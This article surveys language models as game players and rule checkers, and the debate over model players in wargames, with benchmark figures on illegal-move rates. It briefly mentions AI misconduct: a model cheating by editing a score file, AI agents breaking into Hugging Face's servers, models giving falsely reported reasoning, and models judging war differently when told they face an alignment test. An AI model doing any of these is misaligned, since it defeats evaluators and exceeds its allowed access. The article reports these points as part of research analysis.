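A designer who only needs to stop illegal moves doesn't need a full engine. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two smaller functions, one that proposes a legal move and one that judges whether a move is legal. Their harness tries the functions in ten copies of the game, stops a run at the first illegal move, and sends the model up to five failures. The model then revises the proposing function, and also the judging function if it accepted the illegal move. Thompson sampling again picks which version to improve, this time using the share of legal moves.

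In the main variant, the language model still chooses the moves and the code checks them. If a move is illegal, the harness prompts the model again with a warning. Writing the code took 14.5 rounds on average and 64 for chess. In fresh test runs on 145 games from TextArena, a collection of text games, every action was legal. In actual play, the checked model made slightly more errors, with between 96.6% and 100% of its moves legal across 16 one-player games. In a peg-jumping puzzle, the share of legal moves rose from 68% without the code to 98% with it.

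Over 16 two-player games, Flash with the checker won 56% against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38%. It won 65% against Flash without the checker. The second comparison is more useful because both sides used the same model and prompt. Lou and colleagues removed the lists of legal moves that some of the games normally print, so the checker would probably add less in a harness that supplies them.

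In the most extreme variant, the search over programs rewards high scores as well as legal moves, and the finished program plays without calling a language model. Across 16 one-player games, the code had an average score of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the code in three, with eight ties, so the code's higher average came from large leads in those three games. Running the code cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

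This last variant is a scripted player whose script is written by a language model. It removes one old drawback of scripts, because the model can write a new one when the rules change. But Lou and colleagues did not try it in two-player games, where the code would have to plan around an opponent, so it remains untested for multi-agent simulation.

### Translating stories and strategies

Many social simulations start from a short story instead of a rulebook. In *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios*, Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 110 such stories into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, a process they call *autoformalization*. Each story described one of five classic games in which two players each choose between two actions. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player always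 does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

Almost all the programs were valid Prolog, but fewer described the right game. When the story gave the payoffs as numbers, 86% of each model's programs had them right. When the story described the payoffs only in words, such as "minor sentences", the model had to invent numbers, and these were in the order the game requires in 67% of Claude's programs and 68% of GPT-4o's.

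Matching Pennies was the worst case, at 34% and 30%. In that game, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Mensfelt and colleagues suspect that some stories named the winner but didn't say that the other player loses, which most people would infer without noticing.

The models also translated strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. GPT-4o got all of them right and Claude made two mistakes. In a separate experiment, the researchers used one translated program for each of the five games to run a tournament between six strategies. Choosing the best reply to the opponent's previous move did best on average, with copying close behind. This method is attractive for simple social experiments because a researcher can read every rule and strategy before the first round. Both models date from 2024, so current ones probably make fewer errors.

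### Rebuilding a game to check its rulebook

Translating a rulebook into a program can also expose faults in the rulebook. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new two-player betting games, each with an engine and a matching rulebook. Twelve models played 50 of these games in more than 40,000 matches. In each match, the model received the rulebook and a menu of legal actions.

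Rulebook errors like those in *RuleSmith* could distort such a tournament. To find them, the researchers had a model from another family rebuild each game from its rulebook alone, then compared the rebuild with the real engine. If the two differ, the rulebook, the engine or the rebuild is wrong.

The comparison raised 82 flags in the 50 games. Most were errors in the rebuild, and some repeated known problems. Two were new faults in the wording: a "face-up" discard pile whose cards only the discarder learned, and a "top card" that the text never defined. The rebuild was useful for finding faults, but it had so many errors of its own that playing on an untested translated program would be risky.

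To measure how many faults the method misses, the researchers planted changes in ten of the engines. Some changes altered play, for instance by removing a legal action or charging a cost one step late, while others, such as rewording the text, were harmless. The rebuild caught 66 of 68 harmful cases and flagged none of the harmless ones.

A separate audit found wording problems in 34 of the 50 rulebooks. Most omitted a detail that the engine handles automatically, and 12 gave the wrong time for deducting a hidden cost. Correcting the sentence about hidden costs changed no model's decisions, but correcting a sentence about auctions changed one model's bids.

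The researchers then replayed 542 matches with corrected rulebooks and engines. Decisions matched the originals 84% to 94% of the time. The same models repeat their own answer to an identical prompt 88% to 97% of the time, so the corrections had at most a small effect. One of seven model pairings changed significantly, possibly because the models had changed since the tournament. The errors also applied equally to both players, since each model played both seats. In a game like CivMini, where the sides have different units, a sentence missing from the rulebook could hurt one side much more than the other.

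### When the program is wrong

A language model may misread a rule on one turn and get it right on the next, whereas a program with a wrong rule applies it in every game.

Tests on random games can miss such an error. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, added a tiebreak to a small board game that gives the win to the player with more material if the game reaches its length limit. The tiebreak decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without it can pass every test and match the true game on more than 98% of the positions its search visits. In 4,800 games, a player using the incomplete rules won 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for a player using the full rules against an equal opponent.

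If a random game triggers a rule with probability *r*, then *N* recorded games all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the cost of not having the rule to get the expected harm:

danger = play cost × (1 − *r*)^*N*

With *r* = 0.025 and five recordings, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, the chance of missing the tiebreak is 0.975⁵, or about 88%. With 100 recordings it falls to 8%. Missing the tiebreak lowers the win rate here by 9.1 percentage points, so the expected reduction drops from 8 points to less than 1.

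More recordings make a test more likely to fail, but they did not help the model repair the program. Models from the GPT-5.4 family translated the rules they received and never worked out the missing rule from examples. Adding it to the rulebook worked better. Recordings of competent play also helped. In another game, a faulty inference function passed 8,156 checks and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random recordings with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. But the designer of a new game may not have a competent player who already has the true rules.

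The danger is limited to some kinds of game. In small games with complete rulebooks, Aguilar Martín found that programs that passed the tests also handled the positions that mattered correctly. Backgammon and gin rummy are bigger, and a rare but important error might explain the heavy losses in those games.

### Where the approach fits

Some rules cannot be written as functions. Lou and colleagues left out nine games played in free text, including the deception game Mafia, and Lehrach and colleagues leave free-text games to future work. In a seminar wargame, no function could list every proposal a minister might make. Code could still track budgets and troop movements while an adjudicator rules on the rest.

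The argument that language models plan too badly to play directly has also weakened. Lehrach and colleagues tested against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came seventh of the 12 models in *GENSTRAT*. Given a menu of legal actions, seven of those 12 models never needed a fallback action, and the worst needed one in 0.33% of moves. *GENSTRAT* also computed perfect play for 27 of its 50 games. Five leading models broke even against it, and GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, chose an action that lost no value in 99.1% of its scorable decisions. Search certainly costs less to run, and it may still have an advantage in the hardest games, which were too large to solve.

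Neither DeepMind team compared its players with people. There is no obvious reason to expect a beginner's mistakes from a search that simulates 1,000 games before every move, so it suits a designer who wants to know whether strong play exposes flaws in the rules. It is a poor substitute for the weak but humanlike testers that Xiao and Yang had in mind. Checking a language model's answers preserves more of the model's habits but hides its misunderstandings. New players also misread rules, and a designer may want to know which rules they misread.

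## The dispute over replacing human players in wargames

No code can decide which moves are legal in an open-ended wargame, and nobody can look up the right answer afterwards. Yet planners and officials use the results, so whether a language model should replace a human player matters more here than in a board game. The dispute was active in October 2026, when *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)* in Wargaming Weekly listed the US Naval War College's conference on AI in wargaming and a tournament between service members and AI among its top stories.

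### The case for model players

League and Dawson discuss analytic wargames, which analysts design like experiments and run many times to test a hypothesis. They say that most of the self-described analytic games they have reviewed have too few control games and no adequate measure of statistical significance, which they attribute to limited resources. Players, adjudicators and the structure of the game all add variation, and people in a game are more eager to act than real governments.

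Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a hotline between two capitals prevents wars, and war breaks out in 40% of games without the hotline and 20% of games with it. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting even this large difference, the analyst needs about 80 games of each version. With human players, 160 games of a day or more each would take years. With models, the analyst could write each player's background into the prompt, change only the hotline between versions, and finish within days.

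Because repetition doesn't remove a model's bias, League and Dawson want to calibrate model players against something outside the model. They suggest comparing a model's choices with the mathematically best ones, with decisions in historical crises, or with the choices of human players. But the mathematically best move may not be the one a government would make. In a historical crisis, a model may recite what happened, like the one that always invaded Russia in 1812. Human players in a nuclear wargame have no experience of fighting a nuclear war. League and Dawson concede that none of the three comparisons fully solves the problem.

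They propose to start with a few hundred games on one fixed version of a model to find out why models escalate in some games and not in others, a question their three test games left open. They would then take an exact historical situation and alter it step by step to see when a model stops repeating the historical record. Finally, they would repeat the work on other models. They would prefer to store models locally because vendors update their models without asking researchers, although officials may end up using the newer commercial ones.

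Their other argument is that if officials will soon make decisions with AI advisers, a wargame without AI leaves out part of the process it is meant to represent. This argument doesn't depend on models resembling people.

Most institutions that experiment with model players have more modest aims. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which a group of NATO defence attachés played through an Arctic crisis against a Russian team run by an off-the-shelf AI system. The institute, part of George Mason University, gave the system a weighted model of Russian priorities, institutions and limits on escalation to test whether it could credibly act like a state. The opposing team is probably the easiest to replace, because people who play Russia in a NATO game are also imitating someone else.

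*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* states that its developers, who work at the CIA and In-Q-Tel, are not trying to replicate human specialists. In their April 2025 game, six people played with assistants that ran on GPT-4o. Three quarters of those who answered the survey, which with six players must mean three out of four, said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. The developers also defend the models' tendency to make things up, which they call "hallucination with purpose", because an open-ended game needs unplanned events that fit the story.

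Language models can also be used in wargames for training. The U.S. Army War College (2026) is developing a wargame that lets students repeatedly practise building campaigns in scenarios created by language models. A scenario can give a student a hard problem without predicting what a real government would do.

### Whether the data would be about the right thing

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, the essay to which League and Dawson were replying, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games played only by models rest on a "category error". Wargames are a way to study human judgement under pressure, so a game that produces data about models doesn't serve that purpose. Analysts want to know which intelligence reports the players ignored, or whether being in a team made them more aggressive, and they ask the players afterwards. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write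 scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's likely responses, and sort through hundreds of pages of notes.

League and Dawson agree that games between models show much more about models than about how people would fight a war. Kenneth Payne, who ran nuclear crises between models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), argues that models become a powerful tool for exploring crises if researchers can establish where the models do and don't imitate human strategic reasoning.

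Some wargamers also doubt that their field needs the statistics. An essay in War on the Rocks compares the complaint that wargames aren't "data-driven" to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. This is a fair defence of exploratory games, which a group may play once to find out what it has overlooked. It doesn't justify claiming, after only four games, that a hotline halves the risk of war.

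### The demand for a safety case

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame involving language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It is auditable if someone outside the project can check the evidence and reject the argument.

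For the hotline study, a safety case might have to show that the players represent the two governments well enough for this question, that the adjudicator doesn't favour one version of the game, and that the result holds when the model is changed. It would apply only to the decision about the hotline. Matlin argues that ordinary benchmarks can't provide this evidence. A model's score on questions about deterrence, for instance, doesn't show what the model will invent when it has to decide the outcome of a naval blockade.

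The objection applies even to capable models, and greater capability makes the problem more pressing because officials are more likely to believe a fluent and well-argued result. A year earlier, Matlin and colleagues argued that language models were rapidly approaching expert human ability in strategic planning and would one day surpass it. They also reported that military organisations had begun to use the models in open-ended wargames.

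One possible reply is that human wargames have informed policy for generations without safety cases. League and Dawson say that AI should be held to the standard of human play, not perfection. But human games have some safeguards.
Players can explain themselves and object to a silly ruling, and few people mistake the result of one weekend's game for a probability. They might make that mistake with an exact percentage from a thousand model games.

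### Five ways such a game can fail

Matlin names five failure modes. The examples here come from other work or are invented.

*Decision laundering* makes somebody's existing preference look like a finding. A defence staff that already wants to station troops on an island could run 100 games in which the prompt describes the other side as cautious and easily deterred, then report that the troops prevented an invasion in 83 of them. The minister would take the 83% as evidence, though it mostly reflects the prompt's description of the other side. Running the games again with a bolder adversary would expose this, but a staff that wants the troops has little reason to do so. Epstein cites a working group of military analysts who define the opposite of a valid wargame as one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker".

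*Adjudication opacity* means that outsiders can't tell how, or how much, the adjudicator shaped the result. Epstein's test used an exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face. The players followed a script and the dice rolls stayed the same, so only the rulings could change. The exercise had produced four published findings. One of them rested on only 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed each time a model judged the same actions again. A panel of four models recorded how far its members disagreed, but this did not show which rulings were fragile.

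Human umpires can be opaque too, and CSIS describes present-day wargames as "costly and opaque". League and Dawson expect AI games to be less opaque, because software can record far more about the players' reasoning and the adjudicator's decisions. But they also list falsely reported reasoning among the models' faults, so even a complete log of a model's explanations may not contain the real reason for a ruling.

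*Role collapse* occurs when a player drifts out of its role, or when different roles start to behave alike. In an early trial of Snow Globe, the developers gave each participant a personalised assistant, and the assistants turned out surprisingly similar. The developers thought that many factors had probably contributed, and that they could improve both their survey of what participants wanted and the way they built the personas. In other tests, which used models that are now old, the small Mistral 7B often leaned towards diplomacy when its role called for something else, and the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. With GPT-4o, the assistants differed as intended. The "Aggressor" listed aggressive military strategies, and the "Tactician" steered a question about Ukraine towards immediate concerns. However, it is easier to sound aggressive in one answer than to play a particular, stubborn general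 for ten turns while an opponent makes reasonable offers.

*Escalation through adjudication* happens when the adjudicator makes a crisis worse than the players' orders did. Suppose a player sends a coastguard ship to follow a foreign trawler at a safe distance. The adjudicator, whose prompt asks for unexpected consequences, writes that the ships collide and six sailors drown. The other side retaliates, and the final report lists the game as one that escalated, even though no player chose to escalate until after the adjudicator introduced the deaths.

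Epstein's design suggests that researchers could catch this by keeping the orders fixed, changing the adjudicator, and comparing the outcomes. The first study that League and Dawson propose would vary how players choose moves and who sets their goals, but their outline doesn't include varying the adjudicator. That could mislead them, because the adjudicator usually has to invent more when players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

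*Failure of strategic imagination* means that AI players don't make moves nobody has written about. For example, the attacker in 500 simulated crises over a strait might try every combination of blockades, missile strikes and cyberattacks but never quietly buy the company that runs the port, as a real adversary might. A planner who reads all 500 could wrongly conclude that the list of threats is complete. The Snow Globe survey is weak evidence against this worry, since a suggestion can be new to one participant and familiar to specialists. League and Dawson hope that AI players will find strategies people have missed, but the invasion of Russia shows that some models repeat the best-known strategy instead.

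### People are odder than the average player

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever run a matrix wargame as a professional does. In a matrix wargame, players argue for why their actions should succeed and an adjudicator weighs the arguments. Cohen argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not be enough, because it would miss "how weird people are", individually and in groups. People arrive with grudges against the facilitator and favourites among the other players. They also forget things, while a model draws on more information than any policy expert has in mind.

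Suppose one player in ten would do something reckless in a given crisis. A model that always makes the most common choice matches nine players in ten. But in a game with six people acting independently, the chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Nearly half of the human games would therefore include a reckless move, while the simulation would never produce one.

A model that behaved recklessly one time in ten would fix this particular error, so researchers can test part of Cohen's argument by comparing the spread of choices as well as the typical choice. Group behavior is harder to reproduce because real players influence one another. One person's grudge can change what a whole team will agree to, and a set of individually realistic players may never reproduce that. A designer could write a grudge into the prompt, but then the designer has chosen the oddity in advance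 and the game can't reveal it.

Cohen also doubts that a model would keep a secret, and cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to distrust one. This argument is weaker because the agents in that incident had access to computer systems, whereas a harness can limit a wargame player to sending text to the adjudicator.

### What they agree on, and what would settle the rest

Both sides accept wargames as a way to test the models themselves. Matlin says the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. League and Dawson want to map the models' biases under pressure, and Panda and Reddie accept that such games help researchers understand how models behave. Cohen, who objects to model players, makes an exception for anyone who expects AI to replace people in strategic decisions.

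A model's restraint in an announced safety test is poor evidence of restraint elsewhere. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that telling models they were taking an alignment test changed how they judged wars. Across a panel of 20 models, the chance of success and support at home counted for less relative to other considerations. The models were explicitly told about the test, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary wargame has the same effect.

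Part of the remaining dispute is about words, such as whether a game without people is a wargame, and part is about how much risk officials should accept. Evidence could settle the rest:

1. **Can anyone calibrate a model for a crisis that has never happened?** League and Dawson think that several imperfect comparisons would help. Matlin's demand implies that they must be good enough for the particular decision. A useful test would calibrate a model on some human games and then predict the results of others, with a different scenario.
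2. **How much of the result comes from the adjudicator?** If outcomes change little when another adjudicator rules on the same orders, opacity is a smaller problem. Epstein's results suggest that the answer depends on how freely the adjudicator may rule.
3. **Do models make rare human choices at the right rate, including in groups?** Cohen expects them not to. Matching the average human decision wouldn't answer this.
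4. **Does a finding survive the next model?** If it doesn't, every new version needs its own calibration and a fresh safety case, and much of the saving in time and money disappears.
5. **Are human wargames any better at anticipating real decisions?** Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, says that scholars have found people in wargames to act more like their real counterparts than people in surveys do. That favours wargames over surveys. It leaves open how well a few games with whichever officials were free that week would predict a real crisis.

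## Whether the models follow the rules

In a wargame without an engine, someone has to notice when a player breaks the rules. An engine detects every illegal action, so researchers can count them. The usual measure is the *illegal-action rate*, the share of a player's proposed actions that the rules don't allow in the current state.

Studies can report different figures as the illegal-move rate. Some researchers count unreadable answers as illegal, and others leave them out. If the harness lets the player try again, the rate will be higher among first answers than among the actions that reach the engine. The rate also doesn't measure deliberate cheating, since a model that edits the score file may never propose an illegal move.

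### How small errors add up

If each move is legal with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of making *n* legal moves in a row is *p*^*n*. A player whose moves are legal 99% of the time has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of making 50 legal moves in a row. Raising that chance to 95% requires an illegal-move rate of about 0.1%.

Some games are much longer than that. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 473 decisions in three-player matches of Ark Nova, a board game about running a zoo, or about 158 per player. A player whose moves are legal 99% of the time would have a 20% chance of getting through 158 decisions without an illegal move.

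Errors are seldom independent, because they cluster around particular rules and positions. Suppose a player breaks the rules on 10% of its moves in one game out of ten and never in the other nine. Its average error rate is 1%, but it finishes about 90% of its games without breaking a rule. A designer therefore needs to know where the errors occur as well as how many there are.

### What the harness does about an illegal action

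Harnesses handle illegal actions in several ways, and each affects what a simulation measures. In the merchants' game, Reed had 3 coins and tried to buy two sacks of grain for 4 coins.

| Method | What happens to Reed | What the results reflect |
|---|---|---|
| List the legal actions in the prompt | Reed sees that it can buy only one sack | Choices among legal actions |
| Reject and ask again | Reed gets an error message and another try | Play after correction |
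| Forfeit the game | Slate wins at once | Legality and skill combined |
| Substitute a fallback action | Reed waits in port | The model's choices mixed with the harness's |
| Restrict the output to legal options | The model can't produce the order for two sacks | The model's preferences among legal actions |
| Allow action only through tools | The call to the buying function fails | Use of the tools as well as play |

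The simplest way to keep a model within the rules is to give it a list of legal actions. *Board Game Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) does this in its prompt for Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker. The model is given the two available actions, with a few words explaining each, and must reply with 0 or 1. It could play legally without knowing any rules of poker. *BotzoneBench* (2026) also supplies the legal actions, because it is meant to measure strategy rather than rule-following.

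Giving a model a list of legal moves can also reveal hidden information. In Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players can't see each other's pieces, a complete list would show where some of the opponent's pieces are.

Letting a model retry after an illegal action works well if its errors are random. One retry would then cut an illegal-action rate of 5% to 0.25%. But a model that has misread a rule may repeat its mistake unless the error message explains the rule. If the message does explain it, the model is getting help during the game, and only its first answers show what it understood from the rulebook.

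When an illegal move forfeits the game, even a small rate of illegal moves can make a player look weak. A player that would win 80% of its games if all its moves were legal will win only about 48% if 1% of its moves are illegal and each game lasts 50 moves. This is how illegal moves could account for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the chess competition that Lou and colleagues cite. In a test of game balance, forfeits could make a faction look weak only because its rules are harder to follow.

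In *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026), the harness records each illegal answer, then replaces it with a random legal move. Jain and Kumar measure each model's playing style only from its legal answers, so that these random moves don't distort the results. But this also excludes the positions where the model had the most trouble with the rules.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. The software running the model can restrict the output by giving zero probability to any token that would lead to an illegal action.

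Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to buying two sacks, which is illegal, 30% to buying one and 10% to waiting. If the simulation blocks the illegal purchase, the other two probabilities rise to 75% and 25%. The illegal-action rate is then zero, even though the model's most likely choice was illegal. A researcher could still record the blocked 60% as a sign of misunderstanding. Restricting only the format is a weaker safeguard, since an order for two sacks can be valid JSON.

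### Acting only through tools

*Setting the DC* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents D&D Agents, a simulator for Dungeons & Dragons combat. Language models played the heroes, the monsters and the referee by calling functions that moved a character, made an attack or checked whether anything blocked the line of sight. The functions worked out the results from the game's rules, so a model couldn't decide for itself whether an attack had hit.

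Petrova (2026), in *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points*, reports on four models, all now old. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each played 27 scenarios. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most reliable at calling functions correctly, with GPT-4o close behind. The fourth, an open model with 120 billion parameters, failed to produce a valid game.

UC San Diego's *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls* describes the game engine as a guardrail against hallucination. The engine could keep a model's errors about the game state from changing the game, but it didn't prevent the errors. As the games went on, the models made more mistakes about characters' health and positions, and sometimes tried to attack enemies that were already dead, even though they could have called a function to check. Tool-only play therefore measures whether a model looks things up when it needs to,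 which a harness that prints the full state every turn doesn't test.

### Predicting what the rules will do

A player that plans ahead has to predict the state that follows an action, and a model that serves as adjudicator has to do the same with no engine to correct it. Language models were seriously weak at this in 2024. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. GPT-4 received a game's rules, its current state and an action, and had to predict the next state.

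When the simulation's state had to change, GPT-4 predicted the whole new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. At that rate, fewer than 1% of ten-step simulations would stay correct. GPT-4 did better on the direct effects of an action (at best 77.1%) than on changes that then happened on their own (at best 49.7%), such as a cup filling after someone turns on the tap.

Four of the researchers tried a sample from the five games that were hardest for GPT-4 and got 80% right, against 49% for the model. They had chosen the sample so that GPT-4 would succeed about half the time where possible, so the 49% partly reflects that choice. The researchers' higher score still shows that people could handle many of the cases GPT-4 got wrong.

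The newer *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested models on 35 games whose rules leave nothing to common sense. The rules are written in Game Description Language, a logical notation that a computer can run. A simulator supplied the correct answers. The table gives the share of the models' answers that were exactly right, with nothing missing or extra.

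| Model | State after one given move | Complete list of legal actions | State after five given moves | Five legal moves of the model's choice, and the resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95.6% is far above GPT-4's 59.9%, but some of the gap may come from differences between the tests, since Wang and colleagues' games required arithmetic and scientific knowledge as well as rule-following.

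A model can score poorly at listing legal actions and still play legally, because it needs to find only one legal move. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect list in only 15% of positions, but the average overlap between its lists and the correct ones was 78% (the number of moves on both lists divided by the number on either). A model with such a list would often play legally, but it wouldn't choose a move it had overlooked. That matters when a designer wants the players to find an unexpected way to exploit the rules.

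The five-move results show that the simple compounding formula can underestimate accuracy. If Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors were independent, its 83.6% accuracy on single moves would fall to 41% over five moves, but it scored 59%. One likely reason is that its errors were concentrated in the harder games. For example, a model that is always right in half the games and right 60% of the time in the others averages 80% on single moves. Over five moves it averages 54%, while the formula predicts 33%.

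Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73%, below the 80% the formula predicts. The longer task was also harder because the model had to derive the starting state from the rules.

Format errors also lowered some scores. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 95% of the time after one move but only 30% of the time after five. Its average overlap on the five-move task was also 30%, so every answer was either perfect or scored zero. Unreadable answers scored zero, and the researchers noticed that the model repeatedly had the facts right but wrote its answers for this game in the wrong syntax. Such errors explain the all-or-nothing scores better than gradually losing track of the game would.

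### Rules the models added

Some of the mistakes Świechowski and colleagues found were rule violations. In battlebrushes, which allows movement in only four directions, the models sometimes proposed diagonal moves. More surprisingly, they also followed rules that were missing from the description.

The game farmers lacks two common-sense rules. Players who buy or grow one kind of goods should lose any other kind they hold, but the game's description omits this. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the gap when the researchers asked whether the description contained mistakes. But when the models had to simulate the game, they behaved as if the missing rules were there.

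If the model players silently correct a fault in the rulebook, the test games won't show what happens when a real player exploits it, and the designer could easily miss a loophole. Asking a model to review the rulebook before any games is a useful separate check.

The researchers also renamed everything in the games to test how much the models relied on familiar words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the five-move task fell from 73% to 64% with random strings of characters, 58% with numbered placeholders such as "term1", and 52% with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair". GPT-OSS's score fell from 39% to between 1% and 8%. The researchers call the effect of renaming mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings but not for GPT-OSS.

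Dictionary words were probably the hardest because their ordinary meanings conflicted with their roles in the game. An invented game could cause similar trouble if its "knight" doesn't move like a chess knight.

### One rule can cause most of the errors

In Ludo, each player races four pieces around a board by rolling a die. Jain and Kumar prepared 480 positions and gave the models the rules, a position and a die roll, but no list of legal moves. The models had to name the piece they would move.

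In Ludo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat chose illegal moves less than 1% of the time. The rate was 4% for Qwen-Plus, 8% for Llama 4 Scout, 10% for Gemma 3 12B and about 40% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These are small or older models. Ludo was almost certainly in their training data, so the test doesn't show how well they would learn a new game from its rulebook.

Nearly all of Qwen-Plus's errors broke the rule that a piece needs an exact roll to finish, so a piece three squares from the end can't use a five. In the positions that tested this rule, Qwen-Plus chose an illegal move 43% of the time. Judging by the published percentages, these positions accounted for 17 of its 18 illegal moves, leaving aside a separate set of positions about grudges. In a full game, it would probably play legally until its pieces approached the finish and then make repeated illegal moves, a pattern the 4% average doesn't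 show.

The error rate also depends on how many illegal options there are. Qwen 2.5 7B made no errors in three sets of positions where the die showed a six and the model chose between bringing out a new piece and moving one already on the board. It may have been applying the rule, or nearly any answer may have been legal.

### Reading a published rulebook

A different benchmark, also named LudoBench, tests whether models understand the rulebooks of published board games. In *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026) wrote 638 questions about pictures of five games, whose rulebooks range from 4 pages for Kingdomino to 44 for Pax Renaissance.

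The best models answered about 76% of the simplest questions correctly, such as how many pieces of a given type were on the table. No model reached 13% on puzzles that required several steps of reasoning about a position, although hobby players routinely solve them.

The researchers asked each question without a rulebook, with the rulebook as text, and with pictures of its pages. Adding the rulebook didn't consistently help.

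These results can't be converted into a rate of illegal actions, because a model that miscounts the pieces in a picture will misapply even a rule it understands, and most harnesses describe the state in text. The results are more relevant to a designer who wants to photograph a prototype and ask a model what a player may do next. They are also a reason not to assume that a model will use a long rulebook just because it is in the prompt.

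### Misread rules, lost state and bad format

Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, tested newer models in a two-player game without giving them a menu of orders to choose from. Each side tries to destroy the other's base on a 13-by-7 grid and sees only what is near its own units and buildings. Each turn, a model receives the rules and its current view of the board, and can give up to three orders.

The harness treats badly formatted answers and illegal orders differently. If it can't parse an answer, it prompts the model again, up to three attempts in all. If an order is readable but illegal, the engine discards it, and the player loses one of its three actions. The next turn's prompt lists the orders that failed.

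In 54 matches between 15 models, the engine rejected 295 of 5,258 actions, or 5.6%. Gemini Pro 3.1 had the lowest rate at 1.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 2.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 3.0%. GPT-5.5's rate was 5.6%, and Grok 4.3's was the highest at 8.6%. Each model played between 3 and 15 matches, so small differences mean little. Players averaged about 49 actions per match, so Gemini Pro 3.1 probably attempted about three illegal actions in total.

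Discarding the illegal orders kept the matches going. If an illegal action had forfeited the match, and errors were independent, a player whose actions were illegal 5.6% of the time would have had about a 6% chance of getting through 49 actions. Fewer than one match in 100 would have ended normally.

The reasons for the rejections allow a rough sorting:

| Kind of error | Reasons for rejection | Number | Share |
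|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the state | Cell out of view (101); unit doesn't exist or belongs to the other side (55); no enemy at the target (14) | 170 | 58% |
| Broke a rule about moving, building or attacking | Cell already has a building (35); move too long (22); ground unit moved onto a building (13); target out of range or behind an obstacle (11); destination occupied (11); no path (9); too few credits (3) | 104 | 35% |
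| Bad format | Unknown type of action | 14 | 5% |
| Other | | 7 | 2% |

The harness also retried 79 answers that it couldn't read, which are not among the 295 illegal actions. Two versions of Kimi produced 48 of the 79.

Ricci concludes from the 58% that the illegal-action rate in this game mainly measures how well models keep track of a partly hidden board. The sorting of rejected actions is less certain than this conclusion suggests, because a rejection shows which rule the model broke but not why. A model that targets a cell it can't see may have misjudged what it could see, or it may not have understood that it must see the cell. A model that tries to build on an occupied cell may have overlooked the building.

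Failures to track the state would account for only 23% of all errors if every out-of-view error were a misread rule, and for 78% if every error involving buildings and occupied cells were a tracking failure. A researcher could narrow this range by asking the model to state what is in the target cell before each action.

A model that "loses track" and orders a nonexistent unit to move has usually misread the prompt rather than forgotten something, because the prompt describes the board afresh every turn. Some errors may also come from giving three orders at once, since the second order has to fit the state that the first one produces.

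A menu of legal actions would prevent most of these errors, but it would also remove the part of the game that Ricci most wants to study. A menu would be an improvement for a designer who only wants to compare two sets of combat rules.

### The newest models

Current models seldom fail to choose a legal action when they are given a list of them, as the *GENSTRAT* tournament showed. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on ten published board games. The engine gave every legal action an identifier, and the model answered with one of them.

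The models completed 480 three-player matches with about 89,000 recorded decisions. In seven of the ten games, the researchers switched off retries and fallback actions in the program that passed the models' choices to the engine. If the models had made errors in even 1% of their decisions, they would have been very unlikely to complete so many long matches with no chance to correct mistakes.

The completed matches don't show how often the models attempted illegal actions. One recorded decision could include several tool calls, so a model may have been able to correct a rejected choice within the same decision. The paper's cost accounts also leave out matches the researchers replaced, which could have contained errors.

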